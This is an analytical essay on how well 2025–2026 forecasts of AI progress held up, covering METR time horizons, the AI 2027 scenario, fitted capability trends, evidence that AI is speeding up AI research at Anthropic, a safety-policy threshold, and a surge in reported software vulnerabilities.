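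In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. But the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take humans more than eight hours.

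The two forecasts are only seven weeks apart but hard to reconcile. If we treat the January forecast as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 100 hours would be a standardised error of +2.4. It may be difficult to find out which forecast was closer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

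The time humans need for the tasks is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 12-hour horizon measured for Claude Opus 4.6 could then be between about 5 and 28 hours. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, so growth rates are a safer basis for judging forecasts than a single measured horizon.

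Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53 percent a year earlier. On a set of 15 problems, 53 percent would mean solving eight, which is hard to attribute to luck. Three of his other LEAP forecasts stayed within their ranges, and one of them, for AI revenue in 2026, may turn out too high.

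Todd says his forecasts missed because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then stayed on the faster trend.

METR's old trend multiplies time horizons by about 3.3 a year, and its new one multiplies them by 10. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely is right to forecast 5.7, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, because that minimizes the expected squared error on that scale. The forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.75 after one year and 3 after two if the new trend continues, and too high by the same factors if the old trend returns. Either way, the forecaster will miss in the same direction on every question that depends on the trend.

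Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark more like a rise from 10 to 12, when it takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10 to 20. The solar power forecasts were too low for a similar reason.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 percent a year over 15 years. Todd's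 own estimate was 7 percent by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts of AI progress were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. McLau was off by about nine months, compared with 28 years for the median researcher in the survey.

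### AI 2027, a scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that actual progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, 12 months of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

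The scenario's predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5 percent. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

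The 65 percent figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of those were on schedule. The 65 percent comes from averaging within each category first, so that the seven count as one. Averaging all the predictions separately gives 75 percent. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, with 75 percent as the working figure, after removing some older predictions.

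The scenario also differed slightly from a forecast, because it described the course of events its authors considered most likely, while their median dates were later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for an AI that codes better than the best humans, while the group's model gave December 2028.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the scenario was much further off. At 80 percent success, the scenario implied task lengths more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41. Work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks, so much of the gap comes from measuring different things. The gap still matters to anyone who uses benchmark forecasts to predict what AI will do in practice.

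The authors revised their dates several times. Their new model, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the authors, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

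The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. They all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

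A large revision is reasonable if METR's estimate is accurate. If an author had given a 10 percent chance to a different model, in which such a speed-up was as likely as not, that probability should now rise to 58 percent. But METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and a figure near the lower end would need little explanation. The authors had also just corrected their earlier model by assuming less speed-up from AI, and that assumption now appears to have been wrong.

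Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) finds that people mostly moved their dates for human-level AI closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. Everyone in its data who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. They were all reacting to the same new models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent changes would be.

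### How many independent errors there are

Many of the dozens of forecast errors in this section depend on the same thing, the general pace of AI progress. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its table are quite correlated across models, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. News also affects many forecasts at once. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey for 2025 was running, and later participants were generally more bullish, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result among participants who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered afterwards.

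If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, then n errors carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of questions | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of questions provides no more information than 3.3 independent ones. A hundred more questions about next year's models would add little if they all depend on the pace of progress that year, even though writing more questions is easy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions and determined the answers, with four mistakes in a sample of 100.

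Nobody knows how strongly errors in AI forecasts are correlated across benchmarks. The correlation is probably well below 1, since participants in the 2025 survey forecast scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, although both benchmarks involve a lot of coding.

Counting separate periods is a cruder method. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament overlap in time and both include the MATH benchmark, so they count as fewer than two independent results. The survey for 2025 found errors in both directions. LEAP, Cotra and Todd mostly cover mid-2025 to late 2026, and all depend on whether the faster trend would last. That leaves perhaps three or four independent results, and in two or three of them the forecasts were clearly too low. Selection makes even these less reliable, because a forecaster who was badly wrong has more reason to write about it.

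### Whether simple extrapolation failed too

We can partly tell whether forecasters were biased or the world changed by checking how a simple extrapolation of past data would have done. If the extrapolation would have been accurate, the forecasters had the information and gave it too little weight. If it would also have been too low, the trend may have changed.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than an algorithm that continued the current trend, and even the median forecast of the whole group didn't beat it. This doesn't clearly show that the forecasters were biased, because the comparison covers all 38 questions, and many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which continuing the trend is hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give a separate result for AI.

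Superforecasters gave the events an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave the same events 24.6 percent. A change in the world could explain why both figures were low, but not why they differed, so the gap between the two groups is better evidence of bias than the low figures themselves.

For revenue in 2025, extrapolation seems to have failed as well. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Even with the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling gives $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. But the total combines companies that were growing at very different rates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. Tripling OpenAI's $5.5 billion and multiplying Anthropic's $0.9 billion by ten gives $25.5 billion, so much of the apparent change disappears when one extrapolates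 each company separately. (A forecaster at the end of 2024 had fewer years of data on which to base the tenfold figure.)

Time horizons are better evidence of a change, because the old trend had held for years. The LEAP experts' forecast matched that trend at 3.4 hours, and a new model almost reached that figure within three weeks. METR had already published faster estimates by then, so the experts' error probably reflects both a change in the world and slow updating, which system neglect predicts in a fast-moving field.

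On FrontierMath, how sharply progress seems to have accelerated in 2026 depends on the baseline. To compare progress at different score levels, we can convert scores to odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The best score was 2 percent shortly before o3's announcement in December 2024 and 40 percent at the end of 2025, a 33-fold rise in the odds. The odds rose another 24-fold in the first nine months of 2026, a modest acceleration. If we start instead from o3's 18.7 percent, only a few weeks later, the odds less than tripled in 2025, and 2026 looks like a dramatic break in the trend.

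## Fitted trends and the question whether AI progress has changed pace

Forecasters' errors depend partly on how AI progressed and partly on how well the forecasters judged it. Researchers can study progress without using forecasts by fitting curves to AI models' test scores and checking whether one steady trend fits the scores. Several groups did this in 2026, and most found that progress had sped up, but they disagree about when, by how much and why.

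A single benchmark is a poor basis for judging whether AI progress has changed pace, because models go from solving almost none of its problems to almost all of them within a few years. A capability index merges many benchmarks into one scale. The usual method, item response theory, comes from exam design. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is a(θ − b). A model has a 50 percent chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability and, if a is 1, a 73 percent chance on one that is a unit easier. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results. We can then compare two models that share no questions, as long as other models' results link the two sets of questions. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 scores about 130 and GPT-5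 from August 2025 about 150.

### Eight curves, scored on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Taking the logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line, so an upward bend means the doubling time is shrinking.

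The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once, if the bend improved the fit by more than a penalty for complexity. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

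A flexible curve nearly always fits old data better than a straight line, so the researchers tested the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured its error on scores from the next six months. They then added one more AI model to the old data, fitted the curves again and repeated this up to the present. Because a period with many releases can look like a period of fast progress, they also prepared the data in four ways and reached about the same conclusions each time.

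On three of the measures, a straight line fit the data clearly worse than curves that speed up. The two separate lines fit best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving about two to three times as fast as the others.

The evidence for a change is good, though weaker than the number of fits suggests. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods, and the same new models affect all three measures. The researchers also decided to separate reasoning models from the others after seeing how well the reasoning models had done.

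The data are much less informative about the current growth rate, because several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for a year and a half, then by 16 points a year for another year and a half. The best-fitting quadratic curve typically differs from this bent line by less than half a point over the three years, which is too little to notice in noisy scores. But the curve implies that progress will keep speeding up, and the bent line doesn't, so in the fourth year the curve rises by about 22 points and the bent line by 16.

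On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

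### One model above the line

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes many unpublished benchmarks. When it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic also began to report a slope ratio, the rate of progress after a supposed change-point divided by the rate before it. The system card, the technical report that accompanies the model, gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. These ratios all come from the same scores and differ only in which of the three previous models marks the change-point.

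Anthropic's later system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, has the figures needed to see why. Eight earlier models lie near a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. If we place the break T years before Mythos Preview, at a model exactly on the line, and simply join the two models, the slope ratio is

1 + 5.8/(13.6 × T)

| Break before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
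|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

The same 5.8 points look like a dramatic acceleration over two months and a modest one over a year. Anthropic's highest ratio, 4.28, comes from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.6, about two months earlier. It is higher than the 3.6 in the table, which would be expected if Opus 4.6 were about 1.6 points below the line, because an unusually weak model just before the break makes the next step look steeper. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Opus 4.5 instead, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86.

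Whether Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gap above the line is unusual depends on how widely the eight models scatter around the line. Because the line is an estimate, the usual error in predicting a ninth model is larger than the scatter, by a factor of 1.27 if the models are evenly spaced. If the scatter is 1 point, the gap is 4.6 times the usual error, and p is about 0.004. If the scatter is 2 points, the gap is 2.3 times the usual error, and p is about 0.06.

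Mythos Preview's score is also less certain than the others, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. On a benchmark of 100 questions, going from 98 correct answers to 99 doubles the odds of a correct answer, while going from 50 to 51 raises them by only 4 percent. One badly written question can therefore noticeably change a very strong model's score. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and the results for Mythos Preview varied widely.

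The next model, Opus 4.7, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line. Mowshowitz concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model. If so, its release was a jump in level, and progress may have continued from there at the old pace. Anthropic's slope ratio couldn't show this, because it counts only models that set a new record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 wasn't one of the larger models, so it is weak evidence about how fast they were improving.

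### METR's measurement

Results from later models can distinguish a jump from a change of slope. After a jump, later models stay about 6 points above the old line, but if the slope doubles, the gap grows by another 13.6 points every year.

METR had access to such models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

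Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview. When unreleased internal models are included, a single jump no longer explains the data, and the estimated ratio of the new slope to the old rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15. After a year, the models should be about 14 points above the old trend line, while a jump alone would leave them about 6 points above it.

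A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is harder to rule out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart under several assumptions and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the scores well. If that fit is right, future progress would be noticeably slower than METR's figure of 1.9 suggests, even though both fits are based on the same scores.

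The confidence interval covers only the noise in one analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, such as using different benchmarks or models, it got ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any change, to 2.9.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The published slope ratio is only part of the basis for that judgment. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment and, according to METR, removed most of what METR found most informative.

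### Whether progress sped up twice

The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If the recent slope stays at 29 points a year with these models included, the old slope would be about 21 instead of 15. That would mean the rest of the industry was already improving faster than Anthropic before October 2025.

AI companies may have sped up at different times. After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once. If reasoning explained OpenAI's change and coding agents explained Anthropic's, we might expect the best models from any company to be improving four times as fast as in 2023, but they aren't. nostalgebraist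 asks whether Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

METR mentions two other possible reasons for the low figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's may differ because Anthropic's contains more long programming tasks and Epoch AI's more mathematics, and the two skills may improve at different rates.

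A combined trend can also change pace when none of its parts does. According to Todd, this happened to the total revenue of the leading AI companies, which rose 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 as Anthropic's share of it grew. The trend in the world's best AI score can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

Time horizons give little sign of a second change in pace. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is almost twice as fast as the old trend, but it matches the tenfold yearly growth that METR had already been reporting. The comparison is imperfect because METR had added longer and harder tasks, and because a trend fitted to several years of data responds slowly to a change in the latest year.

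### How much of the change is due to AI

A fitted trend can show that progress sped up but not why, because any cause acting at the same time would produce the same bend. In April, Anthropic found a bend in the trend at Mythos Preview and concluded that AI had not caused it. Its most direct evidence, which it couldn't publish in detail, came from interviews with the people involved, who attributed the gains to human research done without much help from AI. Anthropic also noted that Mythos Preview couldn't have sped up its own development, and that the model's major research contributions described in early reports had proved smaller on closer inspection.

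By autumn, METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI, though other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Both can be true, since one cause can start a change and another can sustain it, but a slope ratio for the whole year can't separate their effects. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed.

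One way to estimate AI's contribution is to start from how much faster researchers work. Kwa (2026) considered Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If the code is of equal quality, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

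When researchers' work speeds up, overall AI progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster that work must become to double the pace of overall progress. Because growth in training compute also contributes to progress, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times if AI caused only part of the change. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, that work must speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra settles on about 10 times because new ideas also get harder to find.

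Anthropic's estimate in April was very different. Its technical staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times that, or about fortyfold. The table assumes that progress rises as a fixed power of the productivity gain, with the power chosen to match each estimate. The last column uses a figure from informal polls of Anthropic staff in October.

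| Gain needed to double progress | Progress with a fourfold gain | With a twelvefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times (Anthropic, April) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times (Cotra, November) | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

The same poll answer implies a speed-up of less or more than twofold, depending on an assumption that nobody has tested directly. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had answered them without much thought.

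### A safety threshold at twice the old rate

The difference between 1.6 and 2.1 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links safety commitments to what the company's models can do. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, one threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if this faster progress is plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

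In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was probably too high, though exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From one of the private report's main indicators, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but that these models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was saying in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

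METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't establish whether the true ratio is above 2, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true ratio is above 2 is about 40 percent when the curve is centred on the estimate, and about 55 percent when it is centred on the middle of the interval. The ratio also depends on the baseline. It is 1.9 against Anthropic's own earlier rate and 1.4 against the industry's, and Cotra's summary of the policy doesn't make clear which to use.

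The second condition is also open to interpretation. It may require that AI alone bring the ratio to 2. If AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, the total ratio would then have to be 2.25, because 80 percent of the extra 1.25 is 1. The probability of a ratio that high is about 14 percent on the first curve and 28 percent on the second. If AI only has to be a plausible cause, a total ratio of 2 is enough.

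The decision should depend on how bad it would be to err in each direction. If missing a real crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, Anthropic should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 10 percent. With this much uncertainty, that happens at an estimate of about 1.6. If a false alarm is nine times as bad, Anthropic should wait for an estimate of about 2.5. A threshold of 2 with no rule for handling the uncertainty leaves this choice to whoever reads the estimate, and an AI company has an obvious interest in concluding that the threshold has not yet been crossed.

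Waiting for more data would help, but slowly. If new models arrive at a steady rate, doubling the length of the record after the break cuts the uncertainty in the slope of the new trend by a factor of about 2.8. METR had one year of data after the break, so doubling it would take another year. If progress is now twice as fast, that year would bring as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic could resolve some of the ambiguity immediately by choosing the baseline, the break date and the set of benchmarks before the next models arrive, and not changing them afterward.

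### Benchmarks and real work

All these trends rest on tests with clear answers, and Naam objects that they are weak evidence about real work inside companies such as OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from capability scores gives the best AI model a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success on 1 September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

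Part of that gap arises because these companies weren't necessarily using the best model. Compared with estimates for the same models, the factors are 33 and 41. These are still large, but a constant factor of 33 would only delay progress in real work. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon takes about 18 months to grow 33-fold, so real work would be that far behind the benchmarks and speed up just as they do.

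Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If this continues, benchmark trends overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. But even the fast trend implies only slightly more than one doubling in four months, so moderate errors in either measurement could hide or create the difference.

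One objection Naam takes up is that a general capability index may be the wrong starting point for estimating task lengths. This makes the exact factors less reliable but wouldn't turn 12 minutes into several hours. Another is that some real assignments may be impossible because they rest on a mistake or lack necessary information, and at 80 percent success even a few of these matter a lot. Suppose a model's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon when every task is possible. If 15 percent of the tasks are impossible, the model must succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With the kind of curve that METR fits, the 80 percent horizon then falls by another factor of five. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the size of the gap, but they would explain a growing gap only if they became more common.

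METR's newer tests partly support Naam. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so performance on real work may be following the same trend but lagging behind.

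The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data on this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures for its own work. METR's evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, while the evidence of short task lengths comes from OpenAI and Google, so both could be right.

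## Vulnerability counts and cyber risk models in 2026

Most reported software flaws get an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue, and security teams use the yearly total to plan their work. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST, 2026) published a median forecast of 59,427 new entries for the year, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000. The count passed that figure in mid-September. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries by 13 November. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

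### Two forecasts from February

FIRST's June update put the count 46.3 percent above forecast. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, sets this figure beside the February median of 59,427, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a year 46.3 percent above that median would end near 87,000 CVEs, not the 66,000 in the revised forecast.

*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gives the actual baseline. Jerry Gamblin, a co-author of FIRST's forecast, compared the 20,293 entries from January to April with monthly forecasts that add up to 13,873 for those four months and only 43,757 for the year. The published median for the year was 59,427. A third of that is 19,809, so the count at the end of April was only 2.4 percent above the median's pace.

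The lower forecast was implausible from the start because it implied 9 percent fewer entries than in 2025, although the yearly total had grown by more than a quarter a year since 2020. The catalogue gained about 16,000 entries from January to April 2025, some 2,100 more than the monthly forecasts predicted for the same months of 2026. About a third of the 6,420 entries above forecast in those months of 2026 therefore looks like an initial bias in the forecasts. The other 4,300 are growth since 2025.

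### When each forecast failed

With monthly counts, we can apply CUSUM, the rule that adds up errors beyond an allowance. SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026) gives these counts for 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. The table assumes that the errors have the same standard deviation as the twelve counts for 2025, about 590, and uses the common settings of k = 0.5 and h = 4. It shows the sum S for three forecasts: Gamblin's monthly figures, the February median split equally into 4,952 a month, and the monthly figures from May onward behind June's forecast of 66,000.

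| Month | Entries | S, monthly forecasts | S, February median | S, June forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,305 | 1.1 | 0 | |
| February | 4,616 | 2.8 | 0 | |
| March | 6,236 | **6.7** | 1.7 | |
| April | 5,814 | 10.0 | 2.6 | |
| May | 6,937 | 14.9 | **5.5** | 2.2 |
| June | 7,952 | 21.7 | 10.1 | **5.9** |
| July | 9,761 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 12.2 |
| August | 10,536 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 20.2 |

The first alarms, in bold, come in March, May and June. So FIRST's revised forecast had failed by the end of the month FIRST announced it. The January count was already known when the February forecasts came out, but excluding that count doesn't change any of the alarm dates.

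The spread of 590 is a rough assumption, because it measures how much the 2025 counts varied around their own average, not how far earlier forecasts missed. Doubling it delays each alarm by only one month. Late entries and rejections also change recent counts after publication, so Poleg (2026), in *Software vulnerabilities published per month*, rereads the latest three months at every update. These alarms are clear enough that only corrections far larger than usual would undo them.

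### How the interval hid the change

The February interval ran from about half the median to about double it, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.42 on a logarithmic scale. A total of 100,000 entries, about twice the 2025 total, would therefore have a standardised error of +1.25, which is ordinary on this measure.

The interval had to be that wide because FIRST was unsure about the general level of reporting, and a change in that level moves every month's count in the same direction. If the level had been certain and the months had varied independently by 590, the 90 percent interval for the year would have reached only about 3,400 either side of the median. FIRST's interval was 13 times as wide. By May, five monthly counts had removed most of the uncertainty about the level. A reader who kept comparing the running total with the February interval was not using those counts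 to narrow the forecast.

The running total was also slower than the CUSUM for the February median. It reached that median only around the end of August, three months after the CUSUM's alarm.

The year's total may still exceed 117,673, the upper bound of FIRST's forecast interval. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) counts 13,932 new entries in the first 25 days of October, or about 560 a day. At that pace, the total will pass the upper bound in the second half of December, or slightly earlier by VulnCheck's count. FIRST's forecast gave a total that high a probability of about 5 percent.

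### Why refitting corrected too little

For the update, Gamblin refitted a smoothing model to daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026. The refitted forecasts average 5,668 entries a month from May to December, slightly below the monthly average of 5,795 in March and April. The model had adjusted to the new level and projected it forward almost unchanged.

That would have been right if entries had jumped to a new level, but the table shows a change in their growth rate. Entries grew by about 2 percent a month between 2020 and 2025, and by about 16 percent a month from April to August 2026. Only the last four of the 76 months of data came from 2026, so there was very little data for estimating a new growth rate. Gamblin saw that the widening gap pointed to "a structural shift rather than random noise", but thought the total might fall below the new forecast if the organisations behind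 the increase finished clearing their backlogs.

Extrapolating the new growth would have been risky too. Continuing the average growth from January to April gives about 91,000 entries for the year, and using January to March instead gives about 146,000. In early May, the counts alone were not enough to choose between these figures and a flat 66,000.

The data also ended just as a new cause appeared. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that uses the model to look for flaws in widely used software. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a speaker at the DEF CON security conference as saying that AI-written bug reports went from mostly worthless to mostly valid after the first four months of the year. If so, no method of refitting to data up to April could have captured the change. The forecasters would have had to adjust their forecast by judgement, based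 on a known cause and the likely direction of its effect.

### Who found the flaws

Much of the growth up to April came from changes in record-keeping. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, published 785 CVE entries in January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly because it gave CVE numbers to flaws it had already published under its own identifiers. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 entries to 837. Together the two added about 4,300 entries, roughly equal to the catalogue's entire net growth.

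The growth after April is harder to explain by changes in record-keeping. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* tracks individual products, whose owners look for flaws in them and fix them.

| | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 to 27 |
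| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

These increases are too large to be due to chance. At the 2025 rate, cURL would have had about four new flaws by late June. But cURL and OpenSSL are small programs that a huge number of other products depend on, so they are obvious targets for anyone trying out a new AI tool. Their increases are probably larger than the general trend.

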